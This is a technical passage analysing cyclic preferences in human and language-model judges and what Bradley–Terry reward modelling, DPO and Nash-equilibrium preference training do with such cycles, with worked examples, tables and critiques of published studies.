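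The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the judge picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses by the logistic function σ of the difference between the items' scores θ in that ranking:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

The model allows up to five rankings and is weighted towards using few. The effective number of rankings is exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight on ranking k. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if two split it 90 to 10. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

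| Rater | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
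| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

Some of the highest counts, such as DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 and OLMo's 4.86, are close to the limit of five and are the least certain. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered one ranking almost perfectly but was less accurate with five, especially for the rankings with the least weight. It also did poorly when there were many similar rankings or when coin tosses dominated.

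The human answers came from many people, and the method split them into three rankings of whom to save, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The first ranked children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The second ranked doctors, executives and people obeying the law above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68, while Gemma 3 12B's rankings matched neither of the first two human rankings.

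The method finds disagreement in a crowd, as it should, but four of the seven models have higher counts than the crowd, which makes it hard to read the count as a number of perspectives. The same doubt applies to the factual tasks, since city populations aren't a matter of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A model that is very unsure about a few items can therefore produce several rankings without having several points of view.

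### Are the hidden rankings real?

The mixture usually predicted the answers to unseen pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small or absent advantage to the models having close to one ranking on those two tasks, but their counts don't support this explanation. Five of the seven models have more than one effective ranking on jokes, and four do on cities.

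Better prediction shows that a single score per item misses something, but not what. Suppose three criteria rank the responses in Condorcet's pattern. A judge that picks one criterion at random for each comparison behaves like a mixture of three rankings. A judge that counts which response wins on more criteria, and follows the count two thirds of the time, has no ranking but produces the same win rates, so a mixture model would fit both judges equally well. The simulated data can't show which judge a language model resembles, because the researchers generated the data from the mixture model.

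Correlated noise is another possibility. If a model's preference for puns varies from one answer to the next, the scores of all the puns rise and fall together, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues describe their test as ruling out random utility models, but they define these as models with independent noise. The term usually covers any model in which a rater draws a score for each option and picks the higher, even if the scores are correlated, so it includes the mixture they favour.

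The test also rejected a single ranking in eight cases where the fitted mixture contained only one. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, the excess was 3.3 percentage points. Hidden rankings don't explain those cases. The language model may make the same mistake about a particular pair every time, or Borda scores may be a poor substitute for the hidden scores. The paper justifies that substitution only when the scores lie close together.

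The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They say that their rankings describe the models' behaviour "as if" it came from those rankings, that they can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings, and that nobody has independently validated the rankings. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

### Consistency in triage decisions

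Pokharel and colleagues counted circular triads in language models' judgments about who should receive help first. They used Llama-3-8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size and Qwen2.5-7B, all at a low-randomness setting. Three of the four datasets contained questionnaires from homeless people in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people), and the fourth described 500 emergency patients. Each model judged a random 40 percent of the pairs, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the process with a new random selection.

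The table gives the coefficient of consistence ζ, followed by Kendall's τ between the two final rankings.

| Model | Young people | Families | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.839, 0.896 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.839, 0.925 | 0.793, 0.930 | 0.819, 0.897 |

With this many people to rank, these values of ζ mean that between 2 and 5 percent of triads were circular. Llama had the fewest circular triads in all four datasets, but Qwen's final rankings agreed best between runs. Its advantage was clear for families but negligible for young people and emergency patients. A model can therefore produce more circular triads within a run and still give a ranking that is more stable between runs.

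The two runs used different selections of pairs, so the agreement between them doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer. The study therefore can't show whether the circular triads were slips or systematic cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as they included more people. The share fell in their Bradley–Terry simulations, so they conclude that the models' errors don't follow that pattern. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full dataset, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triads under any model of error. Their simulations instead added new items beyond the ends of the existing ranking, where comparisons are easy. The constant share is therefore not evidence of what caused the cycles.

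### Checks before treating a judge's cycles as noise

Repeating the comparisons is a sensible first test of a cycle, because it costs far less with a model than with a person. For a cycle of three responses, asking about each pair 100 times, half in each order, takes 300 calls. The standard error of the share of calls favoring either response in a pair is then at most 5 percentage points. If the majority choices no longer form a cycle, the original cycle was probably due to noise or a preference for whichever response came first. This test requires the model to answer with some randomness, because a model set to always give its most likely answer will repeat that answer even when it is almost evenly split, making every cycle look systematic. Rewording the prompt is a useful second test, since a cycle that appears under only one phrasing is weak evidence about the responses.

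If the majorities still form a cycle, the developer can add up the majority shares for its three comparisons, as with a crowd of raters. A total clearly above 2 would be evidence against the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose.

As with a human rater, asking the judge about each criterion separately may show whether the cycle comes from how it combines them. If it does, deleting an answer hides a conflict that the instructions don't resolve.

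The developer can also link the judge's answers by asking all three questions in one conversation, then repeating this in many new conversations with the questions in different orders. If each conversation gives a consistent ranking but the rankings differ between conversations, this would suggest that the judge switches between rankings. The evidence is weaker than it would be from questions asked separately, because the judge's earlier answers are in its context and may lead it to give later answers that match. This is probably happening if the ranking depends on which question came first. If the judge repeatedly gives the same cycle even with its earlier answers in context, random errors are unlikely to be the cause.

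## What Bradley–Terry training does with each kind of cycle

If raters compare all pairs equally often and a Bradley–Terry reward model can give each response any score, the model ranks the responses by Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of its rivals. A cycle gives every response in it a win and a loss, which cancel in that average. The cycle therefore has no effect on the reward model, whatever its cause.

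### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Take one prompt with n responses. Let P(i>j) be the share of answers that prefer response i to response j, and let rᵢ be the score of response i. The model predicts this share as σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If raters compared every pair equally often, training minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(i>j) ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the answers that raters gave.

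Each pair contributes two terms, one for each possible answer. Their derivative with respect to rᵢ is −P(i>j)[1 − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)] + P(j>i) σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The two shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − P(i>j). At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for each response:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i>j)

The fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, which is n − 1 times its Borda score, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

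Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(rᵢ), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − rⱼ) over all n responses. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models trained on human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

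The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if every rater prefers A to everything else, because raising A's score always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. This adds a term to f(t) that also increases with t, so the proof still works. A more serious limit is that real reward models may not learn the scores the theorem describes, because they are neural networks that share parameters across prompts and are trained on only a few comparisons for each.

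### A cycle looks like indifference

In Pools 1, 2 and 3, two thirds of answers favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all the Borda scores are 1/2. The fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that could predict each pair separately would predict 2/3 for the favoured response and reach an average loss of 0.637 nats.

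Raters who toss coins also produce equal scores, but for them 0.693 is the lowest loss any model can reach. A developer can therefore look for circular preferences by training a second model that predicts each pair directly and comparing its loss on new answers with the Bradley–Terry model's. If each answer comes from a different rater, about 70 answers spread over the three pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting the pattern at the 5 percent level. The test can't distinguish the three pools, because the difference in loss is the same for all of them.

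The same cancellation happens with a single rater. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset in which one rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses equal rewards, although every comparison of A and B favours A.

A circular triad also cancels out when pooled with other people's answers. In Kenneth May's experiment on marriage partners, 17 of the 62 students gave the same cycle as the pooled majorities. With everyone included, y wins 80 of its 124 comparisons, x wins 68 and z wins 38. Without the 17 cyclic students, the totals are 63, 51 and 21 out of 90. Each partner loses 17 wins, so the order stays the same, but the gaps between their Borda scores (the share of comparisons each wins) widen. A reward model would rank y first either way, even though a majority of the full group preferred x to y. For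 a prompt with three responses that everyone compares, screening out cyclic raters moves the model's predicted probabilities further from 50% but doesn't change its ranking.

### Ten consistent raters

The three pools are symmetrical, so the model gives the responses equal scores. Suppose instead that, of ten consistent raters, three rank A>B>C, three rank B>C>A, three rank C>A>B, and one ranks C>B>A. The majority preferences still form a cycle, but the Borda scores differ: 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C.

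The fitted scores are about −0.13 for A, 0 for B and 0.13 for C, so C wins. As a check, C's predicted shares against B and A, σ(0.13) and σ(0.27), must add up to the same total as its observed shares, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The table compares the model's predictions with the raters' answers and splits each margin into two parts, explained below.

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share | Margin | Score part | Circular part |
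|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| C over A | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The model's ranking, C>B>A, disagrees with the majority on two of the three pairs, and only one of the ten raters holds it. It predicts these raters' answers correctly 40, 40 and 70 percent of the time on the three pairs, an average of 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. The ranking C>A>B would be right 57 percent of the time.

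*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to see what the fit has lost. The method, HodgeRank, is the least-squares fit, applied here to the margins. If raters compared every pair equally often, a response's score is its average margin against all the responses, including a zero against itself. A's score is (0.2 − 0.4)/3 = −0.067, B's is 0 and C's is 0.067. The differences between these scores are the score part of the margins. The remainder is the circular part, which is 0.267 at every step from A to B to C and back to A.

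The circular part adds as much to a response's margin against one rival as it takes away against the other, so it doesn't change Borda scores. The Bradley–Terry fit depends only on Borda scores, so the circular part doesn't affect it either. Reversing the circular part would reverse every majority, with 67 percent of raters preferring B to A, 67 percent C to B, and 57 percent A to C, but the reward model would stay the same. The Bradley–Terry scores are about twice the HodgeRank scores because, for small gaps, the logistic function turns a score difference of d into a margin of about d/2.

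Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the circular part alongside any ranking, to show how far the ranking can be trusted. For the ten raters, the circular part accounts for eight ninths of the sum of squared margins. They add that a large circular part may reflect real preferences rather than noise, since groups, and individuals who judge by several criteria, can have cyclic preferences. When some pairs are missing, they further divide the circular part into cycles of three and longer loops that can't be found by checking triples.

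Noise also produces a circular part, and its expected share grows with the number of responses compared. If raters answer every pair by coin toss, and each pair has the same number of independent answers, the circular part averages (n − 2)/n of the sum of squared margins, where n is the number of responses. This is a third for three responses and 80 percent for ten. A developer should compare the measured share with this figure before concluding that the preferences are circular.

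### Disagreement and slips without a cycle

Raters can disagree without forming a cycle, and the reward model treats this disagreement differently from a cycle. Suppose 60 percent of answers prefer A to B. The fitted reward gap between A and B is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether one rater chooses A six times in ten or 60 percent of raters always choose A and the other 40 percent always choose B. In both cases the model learns that A is slightly better, even though every rater in the second case may have a strong preference.

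Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity and chance variation within one rater. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the inputs to a reward model trained on all of them don't include which criterion applied. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52 percent for one trained only on helpfulness.

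To detect this kind of conflict, they train a model that gives each response a distribution of scores. In the version with normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the inputs are missing information. This method would not reveal a cycle, because the model always predicts that a majority prefers the response with the higher average score.

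If slips are equally likely on every pair, they weaken every preference in the same proportion. With slip rate e, a share P becomes (1 − e)P + e(1 − P), so the margin 2P − 1 becomes (1 − 2e)(2P − 1). Each Borda score's distance from 1/2 shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same as long as e is below one half. If the ten raters slip 10 percent of the time, their shares become 0.58, 0.58 and 0.66. The fitted scores shrink to about −0.11, 0 and 0.11, and C still wins. The cycle also remains, because the circular part shrinks by the same factor.

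These slips can create a circular part even when everyone has the same ranking. Suppose all raters rank A>B>C and slip 10 percent of the time, so all three margins are 0.8. Scores can't reproduce these margins, because they would make A's lead over C larger than A's lead over B. The circular part is 0.267 per step, as large as for the ten raters, but here it makes up only a ninth of the sum of squared margins. Although the majorities contain no cycle, a model that predicts each pair separately would have a lower loss than the Bradley–Terry model, by about 0.024 nats per answer. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of a cycle.

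If slips are more common on some pairs, they can change the ranking. Suppose A is a long proof that raters can barely check. Everyone would prefer it after a careful reading, but only 55 percent choose it over B and 55 percent over C, while everyone chooses B over C. A's Borda score is 0.55 and B's is 0.725, so the reward model ranks B first even though A wins both of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model can get the order wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. They also prove that, under mild conditions, it gets the order right if the noise in how raters value a response is independent and has the same distribution for every response.

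### The effect of which pairs raters compare

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues define the score as the chance that the response beats another drawn from the same distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. If that distribution contains many versions of one answer, beating that answer raises the score more.

Suppose a developer generates paraphrases of B and adds them to the ten raters' comparisons. The raters judge every version of B the same way against A and C, and split evenly between any two versions of B. Adding one paraphrase makes all the Borda scores equal. Adding a second puts A first, because A now beats three versions of B, while C loses to all three.

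| How the developer uses the ten raters | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| Compares every pair equally often | C, B, A |
| Adds one paraphrase of B | All equal |
| Adds two paraphrases of B | A, B, C |
| Never compares A with C | A, B, C |
| Takes a majority vote on each pair before training | All equal |

A missing pair can also reverse the order. If nobody compares A with C, the model can match the other two shares exactly by spacing the scores 0.41 apart, with A highest. It then predicts that 31 percent of raters prefer C to A, when 70 percent do. The data shows no sign of a cycle because the A–C answers that would complete it are missing. Xiao and colleagues credit Noothigattu and colleagues with first showing that uneven numbers of comparisons can lead a reward model to contradict a consistent majority ranking.

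How often raters compare each pair affects the fitted scores because the model can't match every pair's share at once. It has to compromise, and the pairs with the most answers have the most influence. If the shares fitted a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the same scores would match every pair, however often raters compared it.

### Borda or Copeland

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. Every share in the data is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the fraction of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by their number of majority wins is a classical voting method called the Copeland rule. For the ten raters, this rule gives a three-way tie because each response beats one rival. C's advantage in the original fit came from its larger margin over A, which the majority vote discards.

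Majority voting can also rank the Condorcet winner first when the Borda order does not. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A>B>C and 40 percent rank B>C>A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But A's Borda score is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because everyone prefers B to C. Ordinary training ranks B first and predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B. After a majority vote on each pair, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

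Descriptions of reward modelling differ on which of the two rules it follows. Halpern and colleagues say it follows Borda, unless a majority vote comes first. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that training a reward model is "akin to computing Copeland Winners". They define a Copeland winner in words as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up margins, which selects the option with the highest Borda score. The difference doesn't show in their example because every margin is 1, 0 or −1, so the sum of the margins equals wins minus losses. With graded shares such as 60 and 70 percent, Borda is the accurate description.

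### From scores to a trained language model

After fitting a reward model, a developer typically trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model it started from. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution for a prompt:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the base model's probability of writing response y, π(y) is the new probability, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the need for a separate reward model by rearranging this formula. It uses (1/β) ln[π(y)/π_base(y)] as the response's score in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

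The Borda theorem therefore also applies to DPO under the same ideal conditions. The responses with the highest Borda scores gain the most probability relative to the base model. In the three pools, all three responses have the same score, so DPO keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. The raters' cycle doesn't change which response the model favours.

For the ten raters, the outcome depends heavily on β. If the base model gives the three responses equal probability, training changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 29, 33 and 38 percent when β is 1, and to 5, 20 and 75 percent when β is 10. At β = 10 the penalty is weak, and the language model mostly writes C because C scores 0.13 higher than B, even though 60 percent of the raters prefer B to C. The Nash policy for the same raters gives B the largest share.

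Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model should instead give each response a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first, which would be 30, 30 and 40 percent here. They prove that Bradley–Terry reward modelling doesn't achieve this in general. Nor can any other method that uses only the pooled matrix, because the matrix doesn't determine how many raters rank each response first. Two raters with A>B>C, four with B>C>A, three with C>A>B and one with A>C>B produce the same matrix as the original ten. B now has the most first places, with four, but the reward model still ranks C first. The goal also has no meaning for Pool 3, whose raters don't have a first choice.

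### What a reward can represent

The Borda result concerns one way of fitting scores. Liu and colleagues ask whether any scores could give the majority's preferred response the higher score in every pair. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if the pooled matrix has no cycle. A cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down that ranking agree with them.

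Bradley–Terry training doesn't always find such scores when they exist. The group with 60 percent for A>B>C and 40 percent for B>C>A has no cycle, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 would agree with every majority, yet the fitted model puts B above A. Scores can match the shares themselves, not just the majorities, only if the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. Many matrices without cycles fail this condition.

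Liu and colleagues combine the theorem with their result that a panel of at least three raters almost certainly produces a cycle once there are enough responses, and conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. This is true of the panel's majorities, but the standard is demanding, because a reward model fails if there is one cycle among a hundred responses, even if only bad responses are involved. Their probability model, the Luce model, is also more favourable to reward models than their conclusion. Its pairwise preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each response's weight as its score, so a reward model can represent the whole population exactly. A reward model should therefore ignore cycles that are only sampling error in a panel drawn from that population.

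Xiao and colleagues defend reward models differently, by explaining why training on human feedback works well in practice even though the Borda rule can overlook a Condorcet winner. They argue that developers usually collect only one answer per pair. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, as it would be after a majority vote, so the Borda and Copeland orders coincide. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and if the answers fit a ranking, the model recovers that ranking. The result assumes that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to the prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and a rater's answers may be cyclic. For datasets with several raters per pair, they propose taking the majority vote before training, and note that this requires many more raters and answers.

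With one answer per pair, however, the majority on each pair is a single person. In the earlier population, where 60 percent of raters hold A>B>C and 40 percent hold B>C>A, A is the Condorcet winner. If a different random rater judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons in only 36 percent of datasets, B wins both of its comparisons in 40 percent, and the remaining 24 percent contain a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the reward model will follow the recorded answers, but those answers often give the wrong winner.

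The theorem also adds little when one rater ranks all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite such a procedure from OpenAI, in which raters ranked four to nine responses, and note that it yields several comparisons per prompt. They say they know of no requirement that a rater's answers form a strict ranking. But if the raters did produce rankings, the comparisons recorded for a prompt can't contain a cycle.

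Even when each answer is recorded as 0 or 1, a reward model trained on many prompts may fit the share of answers on each side. If hundreds of prompts raise the same disagreement, 60 percent of the answers will favour responses like A over responses like B, and 40 percent will favour the reverse. A network that can't memorise each prompt will learn something close to those shares and rank responses like B first, as the Borda rule does.

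## What game-theoretic training does with each kind of cycle

Bradley–Terry training cancels a cycle out, while game-theoretic training usually makes the language model vary its answer among the responses in the cycle. The cause of the cycle makes no difference, because game-theoretic training starts from the same pooled matrix either way. Deep disagreement that doesn't form a cycle may have no effect on the training.

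### The game and its solution

Take a single prompt and two players, each of whom chooses a policy (a distribution over responses). Each player draws a response from their policy, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one. If the first player uses policy p and the second uses q, the first player wins with probability

P(p≻q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ P(i>j)

where P(i>j) is an entry in the pooled matrix and two identical responses count as half a win each. The game is the same for both players, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Halpern and colleagues point out that social choice theorists already knew this solution as the maximal lottery. Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

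For a cycle of three responses, the Nash policy has a simple formula. Let the margins be c for A over B, a for B over C, and b for C over A, all positive. The policy must use all three responses. If it omitted C but included B, it would lose on average to A, which ties with itself and beats B. If it used only A, it would lose to C. The same argument rules out omitting A or B.

No response has a positive average margin against a Nash policy, and the policy's average margin against itself is zero. Every response it uses must therefore have an average margin of exactly zero against it. For A and B, this means

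c·p_B − b·p_C = 0

a·p_C − c·p_A = 0

The first equation gives p_B/p_C = b/c and the second gives p_A/p_C = a/c, so p_A : p_B : p_C = a : b : c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Swamy and colleagues use the same formula to check their experiments. If there are more than three responses but the list is still short, a developer can find the Nash policy by linear programming.

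### One policy for every cause

In the three pools every margin is 1/3, so the Nash policy writes each of A, B and C a third of the time. Any single response loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others, while the even mixture wins half its comparisons against any policy.

Under this mixture, a Pool 1 rater sees their first, second and third choices equally often. This is fairer over time than always writing A, which would always give one camp its favourite and another its last choice. Mixing doesn't help a Pool 3 rater, who has no favourite, but it still stops the model from losing to a rival in head-to-head comparisons.

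For the ten raters, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. The Nash policy is therefore 1/4 A, 1/2 B and 1/4 C, although a Bradley–Terry model gives C the highest score. B gets the largest share because it beats C, which would otherwise be a good choice for an opponent because of its large margin over A. Against this policy, an opponent who always writes C wins 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.5 of the comparisons.

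These probabilities don't match the shares of raters who rank A, B and C first. Four of the ten raters rank C first and three rank B first, but the policy writes B twice as often as C. The same mismatch occurs with Condorcet's three camps when their sizes differ. If 40 percent of raters rank A>B>C, 30 percent rank B>C>A and 30 percent rank C>A>B, the Nash policy is 40 percent A, 20 percent B and 40 percent C. B and C get different probabilities even though equal numbers of raters rank them first. In general, A's probability is one minus twice the share of the C>A>B camp. If the A>B>C camp gains members only from the B>C>A camp, A's probability stays the same and C's rises.

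With more responses, a cycle affects the Nash policy only if it is in the top tier. Every top-tier response beats every response below it, so a policy that sometimes produces a lower response loses to the Nash policy for the top tier alone.

Paraphrases also distort game-theoretic training less than they distort a Bradley–Terry model. If a developer adds exact copies of B to the ten raters' comparisons, the copies share B's half of the probability, and A and C keep a quarter each. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the policy. If raters prefer one version of B to another even slightly, and judge both the same way against A and C, the preferred version gets the whole half.

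### Disagreement without a cycle

If 60 percent of raters prefer A>B>C and 40 percent prefer C>B>A, A is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always writes A, because any policy that sometimes wrote B or C would lose on average to one that always wrote A. The minority gets its last choice every time, and the same would be true if the split were 51 to 49.

Halpern and colleagues state that a maximal lottery puts all its probability on a strict Condorcet winner if there is one. Leaving exact ties aside, the policy mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner, so mixing depends on a cycle among the best responses and not on how much the raters disagree. The 60–40 population has the same pooled matrix as a population in which everyone ranks A>B>C but errs in 40 percent of comparisons. The Nash policy is therefore the same for both, although 40 percent of the raters in the 60–40 population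 think A is the worst response.

This weakens one of the arguments for the method. Swamy and colleagues describe raters split evenly between two options, where a small error in a reward model pushes the language model towards one option and leaves half of the population unsatisfied. But at an exact tie, every policy is a Nash policy, including one that always writes the first option, and a small error in a model of pairwise preferences breaks the tie just as an error in the reward does.

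### Slips and sampling error

If raters slip at the same rate e on every pair, every margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, as the previous section showed. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change its equilibrium, so the Nash policy stays the same for any number of responses. When the ten raters slip 10 percent of the time, their margins fall to 0.16, 0.16 and 0.32, and the policy is still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

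Slips change the policy when they are more common on some pairs than on others. Suppose the ten raters slip a quarter of the time when comparing C with A, and never on other pairs. The margin of C over A falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the policy becomes an even mixture.

Sampling error can have a larger effect, because the policy changes abruptly when a majority flips. Suppose a developer collects 25 answers per pair, each from a different rater, in a large population with the same rankings as the ten raters. The cycle appears in the data only about 70 percent of the time. In almost all other cases, one response beats both of the others by chance, and the Nash policy produces only that response.

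Chance errors can also make the Nash policy a mixture when none is needed. If everyone ranks A>B>C but answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, and each pair gets one answer, 9 percent of prompts will show a cycle. All the recorded margins in such a cycle are 1, so the Nash policy outputs C, everyone's last choice, a third of the time. A preference model trained on many prompts should smooth out many of these chance cycles, since it can't memorise each one. Near-ties are harder, because even a small error in the model can put the wrong response ahead.

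### What a penalty changes

In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the base model. Munos and colleagues subtract τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each player's payoff. This divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π_base(y)] over the responses y that the policy π writes. They prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which removes the ambiguity at ties. The equilibrium satisfies

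π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(P(y≻π)/τ)

where P(y≻π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π itself.

The penalty pulls the policy towards the base model and can change which response is most likely. The table shows the equilibrium for the ten raters when the base model writes A, B and C equally often.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
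| 0.008 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the base model, so each response's win rate is close to its Borda score against the base model's responses. The policy then favours C, as a Bradley–Terry model does. A developer who uses a strong penalty may therefore get much the same result from game-theoretic training as from a reward model. B overtakes C when τ falls below about 0.12.

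Once there is a penalty, slips matter even if they are equally common on every pair, because they shrink the payoffs but not the penalty. This has the same effect as multiplying τ by 1/(1 − 2e), so a slip rate of 10 percent is like making the penalty 25 percent stronger.

A penalty also produces mixtures when there is no cycle. For the 60–40 population, with τ at 0.1 and the same base model, the policy is 58 percent A, 25 percent B and 17 percent C. The policy would be the same if everyone ranked A>B>C but picked the lower-ranked answer by mistake 40 percent of the time, so the mixture isn't evidence that some answers are reserved for the minority.

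### The case for using a game

Munos et al. and Swamy et al. both justify their methods by citing Tversky on intransitive individuals and noting that pooling can produce cycles even when individuals are consistent. For pooling, Swamy et al. cite Kenneth May's 1954 experiment, although its cycle disappears when the students whose own preferences were cyclic are removed. Their methods don't require them to decide which cause is more common. But the claim that a mixture serves a diverse population holds only if raters want different things, and Pool 3's raters don't consistently do so.

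In the first of Munos and colleagues' two example populations, three people each score three responses, and their preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each response has an average score of 5, so a model that always wrote the same response would match the Nash policy on average score.

The other example, used to argue that the Nash policy suits diverse preferences, has three types of people with one strict preference each: type 1 prefers A to B, type 2 prefers B to C, and type 3 prefers C to A. No type has a cycle of strict preferences, but each type's indifference is intransitive. Type 1, for example, is indifferent between B and C and between C and A, yet prefers A to B. A person who ranked A>C>B but couldn't tell neighbouring options apart could answer this way.

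If raters of these types had to choose, and tossed a coin whenever they were indifferent, a quarter of their sets of answers would be circular triads, all in the same direction as the pooled cycle. These raters are therefore not consistent in the sense used here, and their pooled cycle is not a Condorcet cycle.

Munos and colleagues then slightly reduce type 1's share, to 1/3 − ε, and divide the ε between the other two types. A Bradley–Terry model now scores B highest, so a language model trained only to maximise reward always writes B. The Nash policy writes A and B with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and C with probability 1/3 − ε. Munos and colleagues consider this nearly even mixture more aligned with the population's diversity, since each type prefers one of the three responses.

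The mixture doesn't match the sizes of the types, however. If ε is 0.1, type 1 makes up 23 percent of the population, but its preferred response, A, gets 38 percent of the mixture. Type 3 makes up 38 percent, but its preferred response, C, gets only 23 percent.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example it changes gradually as ε passes through zero, while the reward-maximising choice jumps from A to B. The Nash policy changes gradually as long as the cycle remains, but it also jumps when the cycle disappears. If the ten raters' margin for A over B shrank towards zero while the other margins stayed the same, the policy would approach 1/3 A and 2/3 B. As soon as a majority preferred B to A, the policy would produce only B.

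### How training approaches the Nash policy

A language model can write too many responses to list in a matrix, so developers approximate the game by training. Swamy and colleagues propose self-play preference optimization (SPO), in which the model produces several responses and a preference function compares them in pairs. Each response's reward is its win rate against the others. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes the winning responses more likely, and the process repeats.

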